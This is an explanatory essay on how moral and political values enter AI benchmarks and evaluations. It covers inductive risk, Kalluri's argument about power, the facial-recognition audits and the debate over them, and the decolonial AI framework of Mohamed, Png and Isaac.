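# Whose values and whose harms AI evaluations measure: the critical and decolonial arguments and what they mean for benchmark design

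## How values enter a measurement

An AI evaluation is an organised test of what a system can do, how it behaves or how it affects people. Evaluations include exam-like question sets, ratings by human judges, audits and studies of systems in use. For each one, people decide which harms to test, how to define them, whose answers to count as right and what to do with the score. In 2020 the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri argued that such choices reflect who holds power and that AI research seldom examines them. Mohamed, Png and Isaac separately reached a similar view in *Decolonial AI* (2020), starting from the history of colonial rule. Both arguments draw on the older, more general idea that a measurement can reflect moral and political choices even when everyone measures honestly.

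### The parts of a benchmark

Machine learning relies above all on the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the format to the late 1980s. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had spent years funding translation and computer vision research that promised a great deal, and it wanted to know whether anything had improved. Under its new scheme, researchers got public data for a narrow problem, and every entrant's system was then tested on examples that nobody had seen.

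MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, has the usual four parts. The items are small grey images of handwritten digits. Each has a reference answer, the digit from 0 to 9 that counts as correct. The metric, which turns a system's answers into a number, is accuracy, the share of images the system gets right. A public leaderboard ranks systems by that number, and the best now reach about 99.87%.

Hardly anyone disagrees about how to label a handwritten 7, but photographs are harder. ImageNet, the benchmark at the centre of the deep learning boom after 2012, gives each picture one label, though by one estimate a fifth of the pictures could reasonably have several. The organisers therefore allowed each system five guesses and marked it right if any of them matched. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that under this rule, guesses of miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan get full marks on a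 picture labelled miniature schnauzer, while five sensible guesses about a dog in a street can get none.

Developers use scores to find errors and choose between designs. Buyers use them to pick a model, and operators and regulators use them to judge whether it is ready and what mistakes to expect. Branford and Kraft (2026) describe these uses in *The Benchmark Trap*. They interpret the European Union's AI Act as requiring benchmarks of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems, so a score can help determine whether a product reaches the market.

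Taken strictly, a score only estimates how a system would do on more items drawn in the same way. Even that requires that the developers kept the test items out of the system's training, that the items are independent samples from one source, and that there are enough of them. Any broader conclusion needs further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three for moving from a score to a decision: the decision rule reflects the benefits and drawbacks of acting, it is fair across groups of people, and it has no bad effects on the wider system. The first two depend on what counts as a benefit and what counts as fair, which no statistical test can settle.

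### From a concept to a number

Many benchmarks are supposed to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as bias, toxicity or safety. Psychologists call these constructs, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it claims to. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from political science that separates four levels, from the idea to the score. Their running example is text that demeans social groups.

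The background concept is the top level and covers everything that anyone might mean by demeaning text, about any group. The next level down is the systematised concept, an explicit definition narrow enough to connect with things one can observe. The designers might consider only women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and define demeaning text as text that dehumanises or offends these people or threatens their sense of security or dignity. That is still vague, so they use research on language to choose particular patterns: likening a group to animals, to objects or to a disease. They count how often each pattern appears and use the total as their measure of the extent of demeaning text.

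The next level is the instrument, the procedure for getting the counts. Someone has to read the outputs, and the choice of reader matters. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know the experience, and crowdworkers (people paid by the task online) are cheap but need more training. Any of them would need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples. The last level is the measurements themselves. For example, an output with two animal comparisons and one disease comparison scores 3.

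Every level of this measurement involves moral choices. In the count of 3, a comparison to a disease weighs the same as a comparison to a chair. Groups left off the list can be demeaned without changing the score. A reader with a disability might object that the patterns omit a familiar one, calling disabled people "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues also treat the consequences of measuring as part of validity. If a company uses the counts to suppress demeaning text, for example, it may block answers to disabled people who want help writing about their own lives.

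Their main reason for separating the levels is that outsiders can argue about a written definition, whereas few people without technical training can argue with a classifier or an aggregation script. They say machine-learning researchers often go straight from a loose idea to an instrument without defining the construct. For the broadest constructs, a definition may be impossible to write. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that benchmarking how well a system's objectives match human values requires first formalising the "true" objective, and that misalignment is possible because this is so difficult.

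### Contextual values

Some of the choices above are ordinary scientific ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* separates cognitive values, such as predictive accuracy, simplicity, scope and coherence with accepted theory, from contextual values, which are moral, personal, social, political or cultural. A statistician who prefers a simple curve to one that fits the data slightly better is trading one cognitive value against another, and few people think this threatens objectivity. (The philosopher Helen Longino does doubt the line itself, and holds that even a preference for simplicity can bring politics in.)

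Nearly everyone accepts that contextual values play a role in choosing a research problem and in using the results. The dispute is about their role in gathering evidence and accepting a conclusion. According to the value-free ideal, scientists should keep contextual values out of these two steps as far as they can. Whether they can do so, even in principle, is a separate question.

Benchmarks blur the division between choosing what to study and gathering evidence about it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, argue that no benchmark can include every task, so its builders must decide which abilities to encourage and how much weight to give each. The chosen items are also the evidence, which weakens the reply a defender of value-free science can make, that these decisions only select a problem before the science begins. Once someone reads the result as a score for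 "safety" or "language understanding", the decision about what to study becomes part of what the number means.

### Inductive risk

The best-known attack on the middle part comes from Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Anyone would demand more certainty about the drug, and the reason is moral. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

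Content moderation makes the arithmetic plain. Of 1,000 posts, 100 are abusive, and a platform must choose between two filters.

| | Abusive posts missed | Posts wrongly removed | Accuracy | Share of abuse caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 10 | 90 | 90.0% | 90% |
| Filter B | 40 | 9 | 95.1% | 60% |

Let *m* be the harm from a missed abusive post and *r* the harm from a wrongful removal. Filter A's errors cause a total harm of 10*m* + 90*r*, and filter B's cause 40*m* + 9*r*. A is the better filter only if 30*m* is greater than 81*r*, which means a miss must be more than 2.7 times as harmful as a wrongful removal. Collecting another million posts would make the estimated error rates more precise but would not show whether the true ratio is 2 or 5. The harms also fall on different people, since misses hurt the targets of abuse and wrongful removals hurt people whose harmless posts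 are taken down.

Ranking by accuracy puts B first, ranking by the share of abuse caught puts A first, and neither ranking is neutral. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that ranking by accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability.

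The same holds for how a single filter is set. Most filters output a probability that a post breaks the rules, and someone picks the cut-off above which the post comes down. If the probabilities are reliable, the cut-off that minimises expected harm is *r*/(*m* + *r*), where *r* is the harm of a wrongful removal and *m* is the harm of a miss. If the two harms are equal, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss is 2.7 times as harmful as a wrongful removal, it is 27%, and if nine times as harmful, 10%.

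Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found the problem Rudner saw in the final verdict much earlier, in the labelling of data. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats fed dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and regulators came to rely on it. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven experts could not agree and took majority votes. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be, and one who calls every such slide cancerous makes regulation costlier than it may need to be. Hiding which rats received which dose would help, but the higher doses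 left visible damage that revealed which rats had received them.

A rater deciding whether a borderline post is abusive is in the pathologist's position, usually with less training and less time.

Values also affect how people interpret benchmark results. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes for American children at age 15 from surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that wrongly concluding that such outcomes are unpredictable could deprive families of useful help, while wrongly concluding that they are predictable could direct public money to prediction schemes that fail the people they are meant for. How much evidence to require for either conclusion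 depends partly on which mistake seems worse.

### The case for leaving values to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, but concluded that scientists should therefore report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. For example, a doctor who wants to inoculate children and a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys both need to know whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The same evidence may be good enough for the vet but not for the doctor. In that case, a scientist's verdict that the vaccine is safe or unsafe would be wrong for one of them, but a probability would let each decide for themselves.

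Rudner had anticipated this objection. He wrote that to report that the probability is *p* is to accept the hypothesis that it is *p*, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he conceded that the difficulties with his view might be fatal to it. One difficulty he noted is that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws and attach no probability to them. Another philosopher, Isaac Levi, defended the value-free ideal by arguing that a researcher who follows a profession's fixed standard, such as the 5% significance level, makes no personal moral choice. This defense moves the value judgment from the individual scientist to whoever set the standard, and in the case of benchmarks, that is the judgment the critics want to examine. Philosophers still disagree about whether Jeffrey and Levi have been answered.

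Jeffrey's advice is sound but incomplete for benchmark design. A tester who publishes both error counts for filters A and B, and not just their accuracy, lets a children's forum and a news archive each apply its own ratio for weighing the two errors. Some scores also avoid fixing one ratio in advance. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, is equivalent to averaging a filter's losses over every possible ratio. Medical statisticians have objected that this gives weight to ratios no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues respond with a version limited to a plausible range, but someone still has to decide which ratios are plausible.

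Douglas's reply is more serious. Users can adjust only for choices they can see, and many were made before any probability existed. Suppose a second panel of raters looks at the 90 posts that filter A wrongly removed and judges 20 of them abusive after all, and suppose filter B had left all 20 up. Filter A now has 10 misses and 70 wrongful removals, and filter B has 60 misses and 9 wrongful removals. The break-even ratio falls from 2.7 to about 1.2. A platform that considers a miss twice as bad as a wrongful removal should now switch from B to A, even though neither the filters nor the platform's values have changed. Publishing the raters' disagreements would help with this problem, whereas publishing probabilities does not.

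### Three separate claims

Critics of AI evaluation often fail to separate three claims that each need their own support: that values are unavoidable in tests, that the values now in them are those of the powerful, and that this harms people.

The arguments so far make a strong case that values are unavoidable wherever a test leads to a decision or its labels need judgment. They don't establish whose values enter, since a patients' group writing a benchmark would need a cost ratio as much as a hospital chain would.

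Whether a benchmark reflects the values of the powerful is a factual question that depends on who chose the items, labels and metric, and whether other people would have chosen differently. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks in which mostly elite Western institutions had built the popular ones, and several over-represented men and Western places. Such authorship is relevant evidence, but it does not prove a conflict of values. For example, a company exercises power when it tests its chatbot for dangerous medical advice, but most patients would endorse that use of power.

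Showing that a benchmark caused harm requires causal evidence, because a skewed benchmark harms no one if nobody uses it. Mohamed and colleagues recount a case in which most of the causal chain can be traced. US health systems used an algorithm to pick patients for a programme of extra care, and in 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it turned away Black patients at a higher rate than white ones. The algorithm relied on patients' health spending, which depends on access to care as well as on need. Mohamed and colleagues connect that choice to the weight that large health systems gave to cutting costs when they bought such tools. The contextual value (cutting costs), the institutions that held it and the patients who lost care are all identifiable. But this case concerns a tool in use rather than a benchmark. To show that a benchmark did similar damage, one would have to trace how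 its score influenced a decision to build, buy or approve a system, and how that decision affected people.

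## Kalluri's argument: ask how AI shifts power

The patients in the US health-care case had no say in the algorithm that ranked them, and the health systems that did choose it wanted to cut costs. Kalluri (2020), in *Don't ask if AI is good or fair*, argued that AI usually works this way. The one-page opinion article appeared in *Nature* on 9 July 2020, three days before thousands of researchers met online for one of the field's largest conferences. It can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

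1. "Fair" and "good" are so elastic that people can apply them to any AI system, so the words rule nothing out.
2. AI researchers mostly supply accurate information to decision makers such as police forces, advertisers, hospitals and employers. They rarely serve data subjects, Kalluri's term for the people whom a system tracks, often without their consent, and for the poorly paid workers who label its training photographs.
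3. Some decision makers exploit or oppress data subjects. In their hands, a more accurate system does more harm.
4. Therefore people should judge AI research by how it shifts power.

The second premise is a factual claim for which the article gives no figures, though Kalluri and others later surveyed the values that machine-learning papers express. The third matters most for benchmarks, because most of them reward accuracy, generality and efficiency. Kalluri did not think that pledges of fairness and transparency solve the problem, since the institutions that own the systems also decide what those words mean. The conclusion also assumes, though the article does not say so, that people can tell which way power is shifting and can tell early enough for the answer to affect the research.

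Kalluri made several practical proposals:

- Researchers should restrict their ties to powerful institutions that benefit from monitoring people.
- They should listen to, cite and work with the communities that surveillance has hit hardest, often women and people who are Black, Indigenous, LGBT+, poor or disabled.
- Conferences and research institutions should give members of these communities prominent speaking slots, funding and leadership roles.
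- Funders and publishers should require a discussion of how the research shifts power, and assess it.
- Researchers should build tools that let data subjects investigate an AI system, contest it, opt out of it or dismantle it.

### The dispute over better facial recognition

Kalluri's example of harmful accuracy was facial recognition, which critics had been arguing about for three years. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The face benchmarks they examined contained few dark-skinned people: 79.6% of the faces in one and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. They therefore built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted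 the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. These were the error rates in 2017:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A buyer who saw only the last column would not have known that two of the programs misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. Poor photographs do not seem to explain the gap. The South African pictures were the most consistent in pose and lighting, and among those, Microsoft's program misclassified only darker-skinned women.

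The companies received the results in December 2017, and all three had released new versions a little over six months later. By August 2018, the difference in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from about 21 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from about 34 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its copy of the test, much lower than the 17% in the outside retest, because it counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence.

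This was successful benchmark design, within limits. Guessing gender and identifying someone are different tasks, so progress on one may not carry over to the other. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST tested 189 programs on whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the program.

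Some Black critics did not want facial recognition to get better at identifying Black people. The programmer Nabil Hassein had heard Buolamwini describe putting on a white mask so that face software would detect her, and sympathised. But *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (Hassein, 2017) asked whose interests a system would serve once it could reliably identify Black people. Police databases already held the faces of half of American adults, and Baltimore's police had used the technology to identify people who joined the unrest after the killing of Freddie Gray, a Black man. Hassein argued that as long as the state controlled the cameras, being hard to recognise gave Black people a small, temporary advantage, and that they would do better to demand that police stop using the technology.

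In The Daily Beast's *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*, Zoé Samudzi argued that better facial recognition would refine surveillance without ending wrongful arrests, because American police already arrest Black people for "fitting the description". Samudzi was answering the objection that bad recognition gets innocent people arrested. In trials by London's police, 98.1% of the matches were false, and Amazon's software had wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to mugshots.

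That answer is incomplete, because when the police arrest someone over a false match, better matching would have prevented that harm, whatever else is wrong with policing. But a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer false matches. If a vendor halves the rate and the police, now trusting the system, scan ten times as many faces, they will get five times as many false matches.

Making the data more varied can also cause harm. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's social effects, describes how people collecting face scans approached Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta and paid them with $5 Starbucks gift cards. The essay links this to "predatory inclusion", Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term for programmes that bring marginalised people in and leave them worse off.

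Buolamwini and Gebru had themselves warned about police use of facial recognition, and wrote that accountability should include consent and redress, but their audit recommended closing the error gaps. In June 2020, during mass protests over racism, the companies moved some way towards Hassein's position. IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. Dasha Pruss, in an essay that the Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarised, extends the critics' case to "carceral AI", which includes programs that predict reoffending, predictive policing and electronic monitoring.

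A hypothetical case shows why the two sides could disagree about the same improvement. Suppose a developer improves a system so that it correctly identifies 99% of people in one group, up from 65%. Police use it on 1,000 members of the group at a protest and identify 990 of them instead of 650. A benefits office uses it to log in 1,000 claimants from the same group and wrongly refuses 10 of them instead of 350. A benchmark would record the same gain in both places. At the protest, 340 more people lose the anonymity that protected them from reprisals, and the police gain power over them. At the benefits office, 340 more people get into their accounts without persuading an official that the system is wrong.

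These shifts in power also depend on the rules around the system. The police gain less if a judge must approve each search. The claimants may lose power if the office closes its counters and makes face scans compulsory. To report the effect on power, an evaluator would have to find out who runs the system, what happens to the people it identifies and whether they can refuse, none of which an accuracy score measures.

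### Putting a number on power

Kalluri's article never defines power, so its complaint about "fair" and "good" also applies to "power". For example, the maker of a street-camera network could claim that the cameras empower the neighbourhood. *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020; presented at FAccT 2021) proposes a definition of power precise enough to calculate.

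Economists who study welfare often begin with weights that state how much a unit of benefit to each person should count, and work out the best policy from there. Kasy and Abebe go the other way: they take the policy as given and ask which weights would make it the best one. Suppose a treatment costs *c* per person and improves the lives of people with characteristics *x* by an average of Δ(*x*), where Δ(*x*) is positive. An institution that treats these people acts as if their weight, ω(*x*), satisfies

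ω(*x*) > *c* / Δ(*x*)

and one that refuses them acts as if ω(*x*) < *c* / Δ(*x*). Kasy and Abebe treat these implied weights as one measure of people's effective social power.

For example, suppose a care programme costs $1,000 per patient and is worth $2,000 to the average patient in group P and $4,000 to the average patient in group Q. A hospital admits P and turns Q away. P's weight must then be above 1,000/2,000, or 0.5, and Q's below 1,000/4,000, or 0.25. The hospital is acting as if a dollar of benefit to a patient in P were worth more than twice as much as a dollar of benefit to a patient in Q.

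This gives an auditor something specific to raise with the hospital, but it doesn't quite measure power. A hospital that mistook Q's low medical spending for good health would produce the same weights without caring any less about Q. A high weight also shows only that a decision favours someone, not that they control it. A well-loved child has a high weight in the family budget but no control over it. Kasy and Abebe treat control as a separate question of who owns the data and who picks the algorithm's objective. In a later chapter, Kasy argues for democratic control of algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. This kind of control is closer to Kalluri's concern, and an evaluator can examine it without a formula by asking who can change the system, refuse it or appeal against it.

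Kasy and Abebe also strengthen Kalluri's case for being suspicious of the word "fair". Many definitions of algorithmic fairness require equal treatment for people of equal merit, where merit is whatever the algorithm's owner wants to predict. An employer that perfectly predicted which applicants would be profitable and hired exactly those would be fair under these definitions, however unequal the result.

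They illustrated this with records from COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in US courts on their risk of reoffending. Their fairness standard was predictive parity, which requires that defendants flagged as medium or high risk reoffend at the same rate in each racial group. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical sets. One lowered every Black defendant's score by a point and raised every white defendant's by a point. The other gave the maximum score to everyone who reoffended within two years and the minimum to everyone else. They then estimated how long defendants would spend in jail under each.

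| | Flagged defendants who reoffend (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Average days in jail (all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 44 |
| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 44 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 57 |

Each row is fairer than the one above by the standard of predictive parity. But the gap in jail time between Black and white defendants roughly doubles, from about 12 days in the first row to 23 in the second, and then stays there. With perfect prediction, which is completely fair by this standard, the average defendant spends 13 more days in jail than under the actual scores.

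These are rough estimates. They rest on what Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption, that the scores are effectively random among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, such as race, age, criminal record and charge. Some of the extra jail time also comes from giving every reoffender the top score. With those cautions, the last row is an example of what Kalluri described, a more accurate system that is worse for the people it scores.

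### Shifts of power that people want

The COMPAS calculation also leaves out people whom the extra days in jail would protect from crime, some of whom may welcome better predictions for courts. Many gains in institutional power are welcome, even when they strengthen the state against the people it is watching. Most voters would approve of software that helps a tax office find hidden income or a labour inspector find unpaid wages. Taking power away from institutions can also do harm, as when a tool for hiding from the police mainly helps fraudsters. Kalluri called for a field that exposes systems that concentrate power, but that goal gives little help in judging whether a tax office uses its power well.

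Kalluri's defenders can reply that the question about power identifies what needs justifying and does not by itself condemn anything. Once it is clear that the tax office gains power, one can ask whether the law limits how it uses the software, whether taxpayers can appeal, and whether the office will pursue rich evaders as readily as poor ones. This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the original claim. Deciding whether the limits and appeals are adequate means deciding what is fair and good, so the question about power cannot replace those older questions, despite the article's title, and has to be asked alongside them.

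### What researchers can know in advance

One objection to requiring researchers to discuss power is that someone who improves a general method for classifying images may have no idea whether hospitals or secret police will use it, so the discussion would mostly produce guesses. The best evidence against this objection is a 2025 study in *Nature* by Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues of how computer-vision research had been used.

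According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, Kalluri, Birhane and their colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, a long-running computer-vision conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. The data covered faces and limbs, people shopping or gathering in groups, and spaces such as homes, streets and offices. According to Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, Microsoft produced the most research of this kind, followed by Carnegie Mellon University and MIT.

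The team read the sample by hand partly because the papers' vocabulary hides their subject. Kalluri and co-author Myra Cheng explained in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, an article on an earlier version of the study, that researchers often write "object" when they mean a person. A paper can therefore describe a method for tracking people without mentioning them, and a reviewer who relies on the abstract may not realize what the method is for.

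Based on the past figures, an author at CVPR can reasonably expect most work there to involve data about people. The figures are weaker evidence of whether that work shifts power, and in which direction. A patent can cite a paper without depending on it, and many patents never become products. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, which can increase simply because a conference grows.

The category of human data is also very wide, since a car that detects a pedestrian to brake extracts data about a human. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower category in its study of papers from 2015 to 2019. It counted work on algorithms suited to watching individuals or groups, such as facial recognition, and noted that even these often have harmless uses, such as tagging friends in photographs. The 90% figure is best read as the share of research about people,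 and the share that helps institutions control them must be smaller.

Researchers can also predict who will use some kinds of work better than others. They can say almost nothing about who will use a theorem about optimisation, but building a benchmark for recognising faces in distant street-camera footage means choosing a specific task, so they can make a fair guess at who wants it done.

### What became of the proposals

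NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had introduced something close to Kalluri's publication proposal a few months before the article appeared. Every paper submitted in 2020 had to discuss its broader impact, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from the 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement ran to 169 words. About 10% of all papers, and 25% of theory papers, in effect opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". On average, a statement used words for the positive 4.6 times and words for the negative 3.6 times.

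Ashurst and colleagues thought that authors had an incentive to play down harms and little reason to engage deeply, though some statements were thorough. Two-thirds of the papers had an author at a North American institution, while only ten had one in South America and three had one in Africa. Few of the communities that Kalluri wanted to hear from probably had much part in writing the statements.

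NeurIPS enforced its broader impact requirement lightly. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that reviewers could flag a paper on ethical grounds, and that flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a panel of ethics advisers. Of the thirteen papers sent to the panel, NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data.

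NeurIPS replaced the separate statement after one year, in 2021, with a checklist. One item asked whether the authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. The idea spread in a weaker form to CVPR, the conference in the surveillance study, which "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work, according to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022).

NeurIPS's 2026 handbook still requires the checklist and still makes a section on broader impacts optional. In its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS advises reviewers of evaluation and dataset papers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject, and that authors deserve credit for being open about harms. Authors therefore have less reason to hide problems, but they can usually leave them unfixed. The code of ethics has more force because NeurIPS can refuse or withdraw a paper that violates it. The code opposes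 surveillance that predicts characteristics such as race or sexuality or that endangers anyone's well-being, and it asks the makers of new datasets to report how well the data represent the intended population. It has headings on discrimination, surveillance and human rights, but it does not ask authors to say who would gain power over whom.

Kalluri's appeal to keep a distance from institutions that monitor people is still only an appeal. In the 2025 announcement from Trinity College Dublin, Birhane was still urging computer-vision researchers to claim a right of conscientious objection and cancel surveillance projects.

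Kalluri also wanted funders to assess shifts of power in grant applications. Starting there makes sense because a funder can still ask for a different project. By the time authors reach a conference checklist, they have already collected the data and built the system. Ashurst and colleagues hoped that the lessons of 2020 would help funders who were considering their own impact statements.

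## The decolonial argument of Mohamed, Png and Isaac

Kalluri wanted researchers to ask who gains power from an AI system. Mohamed and colleagues, who had submitted their paper six months before Kalluri's article appeared, asked how some countries, companies and peoples came to have so much more power than others. Much of their answer is colonial rule, which they think still shapes where companies build AI, whom they test it on and whose ideas go into it.

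Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and Marie-Therese Png was at the University of Oxford. Mohamed had already set out the three views of decolonisation in their 2020 paper two years earlier, in 2018. He was unsure about the word then, because it was turning into a slogan for every kind of social justice and AI researchers were already working on many of the same questions under plainer names, such as fairness and accountability. The three kept the word in the 2020 paper because they had come to think that any discussion of power in AI is incomplete without colonial history.

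### What outlasts colonial rule

Historical colonialism meant taking land, exploiting labour and natural resources, and controlling how a society was run. Coloniality refers to the patterns of power that remained after the colonies became independent. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano held that these patterns work through four kinds of control. As *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (Mollema, 2024) summarises them, the nation-state controls authority, capitalism controls the economy, the bourgeois family controls gender and sexuality, and Eurocentrism controls knowledge by treating European ways of thinking as the standard for everyone.

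Control of knowledge is the part most relevant to testing. Suppose a former colony governs itself but still examines its schoolchildren in English, the coloniser's language. A child who reasons well in Shona, a language of southern Africa, may get a low mark, though nobody now in charge intends this.

Mohamed and colleagues also use an older model of metropole and periphery. The metropole is the centre that sets the rules, and the periphery has less power and contests them. They suggest that technology corporations, as well as countries, can be metropoles, with consumers and civil society at the periphery. DeepMind's owner fits that description, though the companies they criticise by name are Cambridge Analytica and Palantir. Mohamed and colleagues published the paper as their personal views. Their jobs may help explain why they want to change AI research from within, whereas Kalluri wanted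 researchers to restrict their ties to powerful institutions.

Independence ended colonial government, but the paper is about what its authors call structural decolonisation, which means undoing the patterns that remained. They describe three views of how to do this:

- The decentring view rejects imitation of the West and starts from local histories, problems and solutions. The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, for example, argued against English as the unquestioned language of teaching.
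- The additive-inclusive view keeps existing knowledge but recognises alternatives and gives them room to grow.
- The engagement view examines science from the margins. It asks whom the science leaves out, whose interests it serves and which assumptions nobody has questioned.

These views would lead to different benchmarks. For a medical chatbot in Kenya, a designer who held the decentring view would begin with the questions that Kenyan clinics get. One who held the additive view would add some of those questions to an American medical exam, and one who held the engagement view would first find out who wrote the exam and why.

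### Three forms and five sites

Mohamed and colleagues call the digital counterpart of these patterns algorithmic coloniality and divide it into three forms. In algorithmic oppression, automated systems extend the unjust subordination of one group to another. In algorithmic exploitation, the industry takes unfair advantage of people, many of them already marginalised. In algorithmic dispossession, rules and policies concentrate power, assets or rights in a few hands. Mohamed and colleagues look for these forms at five "sites", or kinds of case.

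| Form | Site | A case from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Oppression | Automated decision systems | Hate-speech detectors that labelled Black and queer vernacular as toxic |
| Exploitation | Ghost work, the hidden labour of labelling data | Labelling by prisoners and by economically vulnerable people |
| Exploitation | Beta-testing, the trial of early software on real users | Cambridge Analytica's election tools in Nigeria and Kenya |
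| Dispossession | National policy and AI governance | A 2019 G20 declaration on data flows that India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign |
| Dispossession | International development | "Surveillance humanitarianism", in which aid brings monitoring with it |

Mohamed, Png and Isaac write that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, developed and tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, and planned to use them later in the United States and Britain. It chose the two countries partly because their data-protection laws were weaker than Britain's. They call this ethics dumping, the export of harmful or unethical practices to places with less protection. They also ask why the firm's conduct drew international attention only after it had affected Western democracies.

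Nigeria's election could have been a rehearsal for the Brexit referendum and the election of Donald Trump, which came a year later, but Kenya's 2017 election took place a year after both. The charge of ethics dumping can still hold for Kenya, since it requires only that the firm did there what the law would have stopped at home.

Some of the other trials the paper describes took place in rich countries. New Zealand's government first aimed its predictive child-welfare programme at Māori families. Palantir, an American data-analytics company, worked with the New Orleans police on predictive tools that the public had not approved and that affected African Americans most.

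Mohamed, Png and Isaac are more ambivalent about ghost work. They accept that labelling brings income and flexibility, but object to the very low pay and lack of support. The bioethicist Jantina de Vries takes a similar view of Kenyan data workers in the Times Higher Education article *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026). De Vries wants workers to have psychological support and stable jobs, but points out that many have few other ways to earn a living.

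The evidence is thinnest for international development, where Mohamed, Png and Isaac rely on older criticism of technology projects in poor countries and don't trace any one project from start to finish. Their argument about governance is more specific. The countries that refused to sign the G20 declaration did so because they did not see their priorities in it, and an earlier review of AI ethics guidelines had found few from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia.

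### Three tactics

The paper's first tactic is a critical technical practice, an idea from the AI researcher Philip Agre. Researchers would question the assumptions of their work while they do it, rather than leave this to an assessment at the end. Agre's approach is meant to improve on assessments like the NeurIPS broader impact statements, which researchers could write after finishing their work. Mohamed, Png and Isaac apply the practice to fairness, safety, diversity, policy and resistance. Their idea of resistance includes using AI to expose injustice, as in a study that looked for differences in psychiatric readmission by race, gender and type of insurance.

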